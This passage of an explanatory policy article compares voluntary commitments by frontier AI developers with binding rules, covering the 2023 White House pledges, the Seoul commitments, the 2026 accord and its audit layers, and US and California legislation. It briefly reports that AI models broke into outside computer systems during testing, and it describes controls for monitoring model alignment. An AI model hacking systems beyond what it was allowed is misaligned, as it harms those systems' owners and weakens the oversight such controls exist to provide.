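# Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers compared with binding rules

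## What AI developers have promised, and to whom

Voluntary commitments by AI companies are public promises about their conduct that no law requires them to make. Since 2023 governments have sought such promises from the companies that build the most capable AI models, first in the United States and then internationally. The promises cover outside testing of new models, protection against theft, public reporting and, since September 2026, audits of the companies' own safety controls. Over the same years the European Union and some US states have passed binding rules on some of the same subjects. Voluntary commitments and binding rules differ in how hard they are for a government to obtain, who can check compliance and punish a breach, and how much freedom they leave the company.

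A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the clearest examples. A company can drop out of this category by failing to keep up as the technology advances. The category doesn't match the list of signatories to any of the promises below, because some companies that signed have never trained a frontier model and some large developers did not sign.

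### One promise in four legal forms

A rule might call for people outside a company to test each new model before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a user make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The test could be identical in all four of the forms that follow, which differ in who writes the rule and what can happen to a company that ignores it.

An AI company may announce a voluntary commitment to have its models tested. It chooses the testers and decides how much testing is enough. If it then releases an untested model, it has broken its word but has not breached any legal duty to test.

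A safety framework is a document that a company writes for itself. It states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outside testing is one step in this procedure. For instance, the company might write that if its own tests suggest a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, outside specialists will repeat the tests, and the company will hold the model back until its safeguards reduce the risk. The company is free to rewrite the document unless a law requires it to have one.

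A binding obligation is a legal duty, and a court or public authority can impose consequences for breaching it. For example, a legislature could ban the release of any frontier model that an approved laboratory has not tested, and let a regulator fine companies that release one anyway. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 states, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration calling for testing and independent review to be compulsory for the most advanced models, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France did not sign it.

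Under co-regulation, companies write the detailed rules, and the law requires, approves or enforces them. A statute might require every frontier developer to adopt, publish and follow a procedure for outside testing, but let each company decide what the procedure contains. A regulator could then penalise a company for not following its own procedure. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the frontier AI laws of some US states have elements of this design.

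Whether anyone outside the company can impose a legal consequence for a breach is a better guide to whether a document is voluntary or binding than how firm its wording is. Companies "commit" to things in texts that create no legal duty, and statutes often use words like "reasonable" and "appropriate".

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. Eight more joined that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.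 Several of the later signatories are not frontier developers, including Palantir, which sells data-analysis software.

The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), carries no signatures and names no companies. In shortened form, the companies promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company "red-team" their models, that is, attack them on purpose to find weaknesses and dangerous abilities;
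2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are enough to run it) against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, such as watermarks;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate;
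7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are more definite than others. A company either publishes a report on a new model or doesn't, but it is much harder to say when it has failed to give research "priority" or has stopped working toward something.

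In the red-teaming commitment, companies promised outside testing as part of a "detailed red-teaming regime", drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases of new models within scope. They were to give particular attention to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, hacking, a model's use of tools (including control of physical systems), its capacity to copy itself, and bias and discrimination. The commitment does not specify when the testing must happen, a minimum number of testers or hours, or a result that would oblige a company to hold a model back. The link to release comes from the White House's introduction, where officials wrote that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and counted external testing as part of that duty.

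Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so every model on the market at the time was excluded. For later models the wording is ambiguous. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every major model released since. If it means the frontier at the time of each new release, they don't cover a model that only equals the best one already on sale, however dangerous both may be. The examples favour the first reading but don't rule out the second.

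A company's public reports should include the safety evaluations it carried out, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. This commitment also has an exception for dangerous capabilities, about which companies need to disclose only what they can responsibly make public. There is a decent reason for this, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be hazardous, but the company decides what it can responsibly publish.

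None of the eight commitments has a deadline, but the companies intended them to remain in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House presented the promises as a first step toward binding obligations, and its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would be next. Congress has passed no such law, and in September 2026 Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as still at an impasse over AI legislation. On a plain reading, federal law has not yet released the signatories from their promise. It is unclear whether a state law or an EU regulation would do so, because the clause does not specify whose regulations count.

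### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

Companies made their next set of promises to an international audience. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies had agreed to them. Nine had also made the White House commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI. The other seven made the Seoul list more international. They were xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

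Much of the text repeats the practices of 2023, including internal and external red-teaming. Its main addition was a commitment by each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit in the series, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) already had documents of this kind, so the promise partly confirmed their existing practice, but most of the other companies had to write one.

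The companies also agreed on what a framework should contain. Each company is to assess a model's risks over its whole life, including before deployment. It sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. It explains how it will choose and apply safeguards to stay below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches them anyway. If no safeguard keeps the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

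The Seoul promise to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds goes further than anything in the 2023 text, which commits companies to test and report but never to stop. However, the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from home governments and other trusted parties where appropriate, so two companies could both keep the promise while holding back quite different models.

The commitments on outside testing are weaker than one might expect. Besides the general pledge on red-teaming, the companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate, and to explain publicly how outsiders take part in assessing risk, if at all. A company that used no outside evaluators could meet that last duty by saying so. The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets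 to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

### Early access for the US government, June 2026

In 2023 and 2024 the companies promised to find their own outside testers. An executive order (a president's instruction to federal agencies) that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the testing role to the US government. Under the resulting scheme, companies can give US national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable AI systems. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that might do so.

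Of the four instruments, this one comes closest to the example of outside testing before release, because it sets a 30-day window for the review. But joining is voluntary, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. An agency that found something alarming could warn the company, but the scheme would not let it stop the release.

The framework supporting the June order also has a much smaller intended audience than the 2023 and 2024 texts, which were public from the start and included promises to inform the public. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when a group of advocates asked Trump to release it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems. Outsiders could know that a testing channel existed, but not the terms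 on which a company used it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a new set of promises at the White House, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signing came after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems during testing.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which develops its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign, as AFP pointed out. Amazon is also not on the list. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three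 of the 2023 White House list, the original Seoul list and the accord.

The accord is very short. AFP put it at under 400 words, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described two pages, one of them for the signatures. Its substance is four "layers of controls and audits", which each company agrees to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
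2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Only the controls at the bottom deal directly with AI models. The other three layers are meant to check that those controls work. So the meaning of "outside" scrutiny has shifted since 2023. A red-teamer attacks a model and reports what it can do, while an auditor, under the accord, examines the company's monitoring and reports whether it operates as the company intends. The two tasks overlap, since attacking a safeguard is one good way to test it. But a company's controls could work as designed and still be too weak. The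 passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) contain no outside standard for how strong the controls must be, no threshold at which a company must stop, and no link between the auditor's assessment and the release of a model.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as capabilities advance. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That is a fair description of the meetings but less accurate for the audit, which the text requires someone independent to carry out. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form, or had promised them before.

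It is a little unclear to whom the companies made these commitments. The president signed the document, but only the companies committed to the four layers. The signatories wrote that the layers would give confidence to "each company, its customers, and the public". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found that the White House had announced no mechanism to enforce it.

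The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They added that they were committed to the controls and audits whether or not anyone required them, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). In 2023, the Biden White House treated legislation as the next stage, whereas the accord says only that it may make sense eventually. The accord also lacks the 2023 provision that the promises lapse once regulation covers the same issues.

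### The dates of 3 December 2026

The accord had no deadlines. The job of following it up went to a task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

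Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, were to lead a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first official meeting, and instead asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk.

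On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies committed to these steps but set only a target for board review. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

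Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports in 2028. There are also no published dates for fixing any faults the auditors find, or for fully introducing the controls, for which each company will announce its own timeline. The order of the dates is slightly odd too, because the auditors are due on 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for the controls they are supposed to assess. That may be harmless, since an auditor needs time to prepare and could advise on the standards, but an auditor may start work before the company has settled what its controls must achieve.

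The table shows the formal status of each instrument in early December 2026. A checking body here means anyone assigned to examine what the company does, either by the instrument or by the government's follow-up arrangements.

| Instrument | Recipient of the promise | Checking body | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023, with later signatories) | The White House, which announced them, and the public | None for compliance; companies arrange outside red-teaming of their models and publish reports | None |
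| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | The British and South Korean governments, which announced them, and the public | None for compliance; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | None |
| Testing scheme under the order of 2 June 2026 | The US government | National security agencies, for models that a company chooses to submit | None reported; the government cannot block a launch |
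| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | The president, as co-signatory, and the companies' customers and the public | An external auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board; the Super Intelligence Force follows up | None |

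## The political cost of law, and why promises were cheaper

None of these four instruments carries a penalty, and the governments that accepted them knew this at the time. The usual explanation is that the political cost of a law would have been too high. Political cost is what a government or company spends or risks to get a rule adopted, including time, votes, lobbying, concessions and blame. It is separate from the cost of obeying the rule afterwards. For example, a duty to publish a ten-page document is easy to obey but can take years to pass.

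It helps to split the cost into parts, because a promise affects each of them differently.

### Who pays for a law

In the United States, a federal law needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature, and most contested bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Sponsors win those votes with concessions, which may burden other people. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included a duty of care for AI companies (a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm) and a federal power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws, so states that had already legislated would bear part of the burden of a federal deal. A promise needs no votes, so it doesn't require these concessions.

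Lobbying is harder to avoid. Companies spend money on it, and lawmakers have to face the resulting opposition. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light AI regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier AI bill. A government that asks for promises avoids this kind of fight, but mostly because it lets the companies influence the text directly, and the public is less protected if they weaken it.

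Laws also take time. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through. While a bill is pending, lawmakers and their staff have to work on it, and the public remains exposed to the risk it is meant to reduce. A promise can be ready in days, but if a law is still needed later, the government has only postponed the work.

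Lawmakers also risk blame for a bad rule. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit of February 2025, gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects, which is roughly the opposite of what Congress wanted. A politician who votes for an AI law risks a similar result. A promise leaves no statute to regret, and if it fails, the government can blame the company, though that doesn't help the people harmed.

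Finally, states that make binding agreements with one another give up some authority over their own affairs.

| Part of the cost | Who bears it when governments legislate | What happens to it under a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Winning votes | Sponsors and party leaders, plus whoever loses from their concessions | It disappears |
| Overcoming lobbying | Lawmakers who face funded opposition, and the companies that fund it | It moves into the drafting, and the public pays if the text is weaker |
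| Time | Lawmakers, and the public while it waits | Lawmakers postpone it; the public carries any risk the promise leaves |
| Blame for a bad rule | Those who voted for or signed it | It shrinks, but the public bears the harm if the promise is inadequate |
| Surrender of authority | States that accept outside judgment of their decisions | It largely disappears, because no state accepts a duty |

### Hard and soft law between states

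*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, is the standard account of why states choose weak agreements. Abbott and Snidal call an agreement hard law when it is legally binding and precise, and authorizes a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. An agreement becomes softer as any of these features weakens. For example, a treaty may be binding but so vague that no state could break it, or a code may be detailed but have no legal force.

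For Abbott and Snidal, the main advantage of hard law is that it makes a state's commitment more believable, because the state would lose more by going back on it. But hard law is more difficult to agree on. States negotiate longer over words that will bind them, and they may then have to get the result ratified at home. They also face what Abbott and Snidal call sovereignty costs. These can be as mild as accepting an unwelcome outcome on one issue, and they grow when a state hands decisions to an outside body. Softer agreements are easier to conclude and lower sovereignty costs. They also suit subjects that states don't yet understand well, since governments can see how an arrangement works before binding themselves to it.

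Another explanation in the legal literature is that states may leave penalties out of agreements when they expect to lose more from using them than they would gain from deterring breaches. A domestic fine moves money from the offender to the public, but a trade sanction usually hurts the country imposing it as well as its target.

Frontier AI fits this account fairly well. A binding treaty on testing models before release would need a shared body to judge whether an American or Chinese model was safe enough, and both governments would have to accept its judgment. The Seoul commitments of 2024 avoided this problem because companies rather than governments made the promises. China's Zhipu AI could make the same commitments as OpenAI without Beijing or Washington accepting any duty to the other.

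Even non-binding agreements have sometimes failed to win political support. Neither the United States nor China signed the September declaration, which called for compulsory testing of AI models but did not itself impose it. Around the time of the White House accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). When politicians describe AI as a race, even talking to the rival about safety can lose them support at home.

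Abbott and Snidal's theory gives less support to the promises AI companies made in Washington, because it mainly explains bargains between states, none of which can legislate for the others. The US government already has authority over American companies and surrenders none of it by passing a law. Protecting sovereignty is therefore not a reason to start with voluntary commitments at home, though uncertainty about the technology and the difficulty of reaching agreement are still good reasons.

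### The argument that promises prepare the way for law

The domestic case for promises is mostly a case about sequence. Wildeford, who thinks they are valuable now but probably need to become law, sets out most of it. It has three premises:

1. Legislation is slow or blocked.
2. Promises deliver something in the meantime.
3. Practice under the promises shows what can later be made law.

Part of Wildeford's point about slowness is that good rules are hard to write in advance. Researchers have not yet studied many of the harms well, and the safeguards are immature. Existing laws do cover some harms in the meantime. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of Joe Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, the US communications regulator relied on a 1991 statute about robocalls. It fined the consultant $6 million and the company that transmitted the calls $1 million.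 But such laws mostly apply after someone has done harm, and they don't make a developer test a model first.

A stalled bill is a poor justification for a company's voluntary promise if the company lobbied against that bill. This objection doesn't apply to every company or every bill, so it matters who blocked the legislation in a given case.

There is decent evidence that promises have some effect. Around the Paris summit, nine months after Seoul, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its own. No legislature could have produced that many documents so fast. Promised practices may also gain some legal force through negligence law, because courts judging whether a company took reasonable care often look at what others in its industry do. If most developers test for a danger, one that doesn't looks careless. Wildeford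 takes the liability argument from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

Companies can also keep a promise for a time and then withdraw it. In 2018, after employee protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it removed that promise in 2025. A reader replying to Wildeford's essay suggested that promises could even be counterproductive if they lull people into feeling safe while the technology advances.

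Wildeford uses aviation as a model of how voluntary practice can prepare the way for law. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and federal rules were later based on those practices. In AI, the steps would be a policy at a single company, then joint commitments such as those made at the White House and Seoul, then common practice, then a statute for companies that lag behind. Lawmakers who follow this path can see whether a measure works before they require it.

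Wildeford also raises two of the best objections. First, aviation developed over decades, while AI systems have gone from random guessing to superhuman scores on some tasks in two or three years. Second, aviation and similar industries could learn from their disasters. After a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, the state passed its first dam safety law. A sufficiently bad AI failure might leave no one able to learn from it.

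Another problem with learning from voluntary practice is that lawmakers learn only about the measures companies were willing to try. No developer has volunteered to give a regulator a veto over its releases, so voluntary practice can't show whether a veto works. A legislature that waits for evidence from promises will tend to find good evidence for mild rules and none for strict ones.

The most serious objection to this sequence is that promises might prevent the law they are supposed to prepare for. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat the two kinds of law as alternatives, complements and sometimes antagonists. Actors who dislike a binding rule can promote a soft one to weaken it. In domestic politics, a signing ceremony would let leaders say they have dealt with the problem, and supporters of a bill would lose their easiest argument, that nobody is doing anything.

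Voluntary commitments don't always prevent binding rules. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. The EU imposed binding duties on those makers anyway. A promise can even help supporters of regulation, since "make them do what they said" is easier to explain than a new regulatory scheme. Whether a promise makes a law less likely or more likely probably depends on how close the law already was to passing.

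### Congress in 2023

When the Biden White House announced its first voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate and Republicans the House. ChatGPT was less than eight months old. No bill on the safety of frontier models was close to passing, and lawmakers were still deciding what such a bill should contain.

The months that followed support the premise that legislation was slow. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for licensing developers of advanced models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and critics that autumn. The House spent three weeks of October without a Speaker. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a policy roadmap rather than a bill. The July promises are unlikely to have prevented a law,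 since Congress had little prospect of passing one.

Besides seeking promises or statutes, Biden could act by executive order. His order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The order created a binding duty without a vote in Congress, but Trump could revoke it the same way, and did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The president could not revoke the voluntary commitments that companies made in July 2023, and they formally still stand.

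So the promises were a reasonable choice in 2023 if the alternative was nothing. They have worked poorly as a first step toward federal legislation, since none has followed in more than three years.

### California's two bills

California lawmakers took the political risk of trying to pass binding rules. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train. In its final form, the bill required developers to have a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down fully, and an independent audit every year from 2026. It also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the state's attorney general sue.

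OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with prominent investors and some of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. But Elon Musk backed it, and Anthropic wrote in August that the benefits of the amended version likely outweighed its costs. By then Wiener had agreed to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models, remove criminal penalties for lying to regulators, and narrow the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

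Both houses then passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how anyone used them, and warned that it might give the public a false sense of security. Critics make the same complaint about voluntary promises. No one can know how much the lobbying influenced his decision, but the veto concentrated the risk of blame, because legislators could vote for a bill knowing that the governor of the state where most of the industry is based would have to answer for it.

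Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built a second bill, SB 53, around similar ideas. It makes large developers publish and follow safety frameworks, among other duties, but lacks the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and its annual audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 included independent audits from 2030, but the final version does not. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

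This is probably the best evidence that promises can make later laws easier to pass. By 2025 most of the leading developers had a safety framework, partly because of the Seoul commitments, so the legislature could require one without asking anybody to invent it. Opposition was milder for the same reason. But the bill became easy to pass by mostly requiring what the leading companies already did. If voluntary practice determines which rules are politically feasible, the companies have a large say in the law before the bargaining starts.

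SB 1047 and a draft of SB 53 included audits, but neither bill made them Californian law. In September 2026, six companies promised Trump that they would have audits. This may mean that audits are now where safety frameworks were in 2024 and will be law in a year or two, or that companies accept an auditor only when nobody can punish them for ignoring one. A statute requiring audits would help show which explanation is right.

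### 29 September 2026

Trump's accord came while Congress was under unusual pressure to act but was not acting. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described increasingly urgent warnings from the industry meeting political intransigence in Washington. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in the same week that Trump remained opposed to regulation and lawmakers had no consensus. John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of these proposals was advancing.

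The most promising route to a law was talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September the window for passing a law before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee work on a bill would have to wait for the "lame duck", the session between the election and the new Congress.

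Later that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported the exchange from the Senate floor, and Warner's office gave the same account to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

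Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

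Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". Cruz also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, cited the race with China, and said Congress should not legislate hastily or behind closed doors. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, replied in effect that the alternative was worse, because companies heading for enormous stock market listings would have a strong incentive to put their value ahead of restraint.

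The objection is weak evidence of how the Senate viewed the bill, since the Senate never voted on its merits. Contested bills rarely pass by unanimous consent, this one did not yet have a number, and Warner must have known that a single Republican could stop it. But the episode does show that there was no easy way to pass a binding rule that week. Supporters would have needed committee time, floor time and a bargain over state law, and the Senate was about to leave for the election.

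The accord needed none of that. The idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped shape the text. The process seems to have taken about a week.

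In a phone call a month earlier, in the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg had objected to the alternative, a proposed national AI regulator, according to a Business Insider report relayed by The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). The proposal was modelled on FINRA, a body that the American securities industry runs to police its own brokers. Trump had placed the call. Zuckerberg argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask him to scrap the plan. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found that both models under consideration, including this one, were industry bodies, and that every binding review proposed in Washington had ended up voluntary.

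So the lobbying changed much as one would expect. The chief executive of a company that the rules would cover had helped to resist a regulator and then wrote the first draft of the promise. The accord still has some value, because an industry draft may contain things companies will actually do, and this one got rivals who agree on little to sign the same document. But the executive's role is a good reason not to treat the terms as the most that the government could have obtained.

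Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch. Early reports gave no reason. Another drawback of promises is that they cover only the companies willing to make them, while a statute applies to every company within its definition. The public bears the risk from companies that do not sign.

The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the document to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg, who drafted the document, both called it only "a start".

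The accord seems to have given leaders who already did not want to legislate something else to talk about, without changing the minds of those who did. It can't explain why the Cruz–Klobuchar talks stalled, since they had stalled before the signing, and Cruz had objected to Warner's bill before the White House released the accord's text. Outside the White House on the day of the signing, Johnson made no commitment to legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" for its internal controls and layers of review, Roll Call reported. Johnson helps decide which bills the House votes on and had been present when the idea for the accord originated. Hawley called for mandatory testing in an op-ed published on the day of the signing, and Warner said two days later that the push for his bill would continue.

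The industry was not certain its political cover would last. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, found industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

### The cost of not legislating

Avoiding a law is politically risky too, because most Americans say they want rules. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Asked to choose, 80 per cent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose the rules.

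In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough and 21% said too far.

These surveys found high support, but the evidence is somewhat weak. Gallup's question mentioned a drawback, slower development, which makes it better than asking whether safety is good. But it did not mention a regulator, a bill or a fine, and people who like rules in general may dislike a particular set of them. Respondents could also have counted voluntary standards as rules, in which case the accord would partly satisfy their demand. Both surveys came before the security incidents of summer 2026, so they may understate current support. Neither asked whether the subject would change anyone's vote, which is what a politician most needs to know when deciding whether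 to use political capital on it.

That gap largely explains why promises kept prevailing over laws in Washington. The political risks of passing a law come early and fall on identifiable people, such as a sponsor opposed by a hostile political fund or a governor deciding whether to sign, while the drawbacks of having no law are spread over millions of mildly dissatisfied voters, at least until something goes badly wrong. Schatz told reporters on 29 September that if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, the Senate should return to Washington and deal with it, but that otherwise it could wait for the lame-duck session.

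## How the threat of regulation affects what companies offer

Companies rarely take on a costly duty without getting something in return. One possible benefit is a lower chance of legislation, so what they offer should depend partly on the regulatory threat, meaning how likely they think a law is if they don't act voluntarily. Economists worked out this logic in the 1990s for pollution, where governments often negotiated with industry instead of legislating.

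### A deal in place of a law

The standard model is from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator and a single company negotiate over how much pollution the company will cut. If they agree, the company makes the cut and there is no law. If they don't, the legislature may or may not pass one. The company therefore compares a certain cost with a risky one, and it accepts a deal only if

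C(s) ≤ p × K

where

- s is the level of voluntary effort in the deal (a cut in pollution or, for an AI developer, an amount of safety work);
- C(s) is what that effort costs the company;
- p is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a law passes if there is no deal;
- K is what it would cost the company to comply with that law.

If the government cares only about the amount of effort, it accepts a deal only if s is at least p × L, where L is the effort the law would require.

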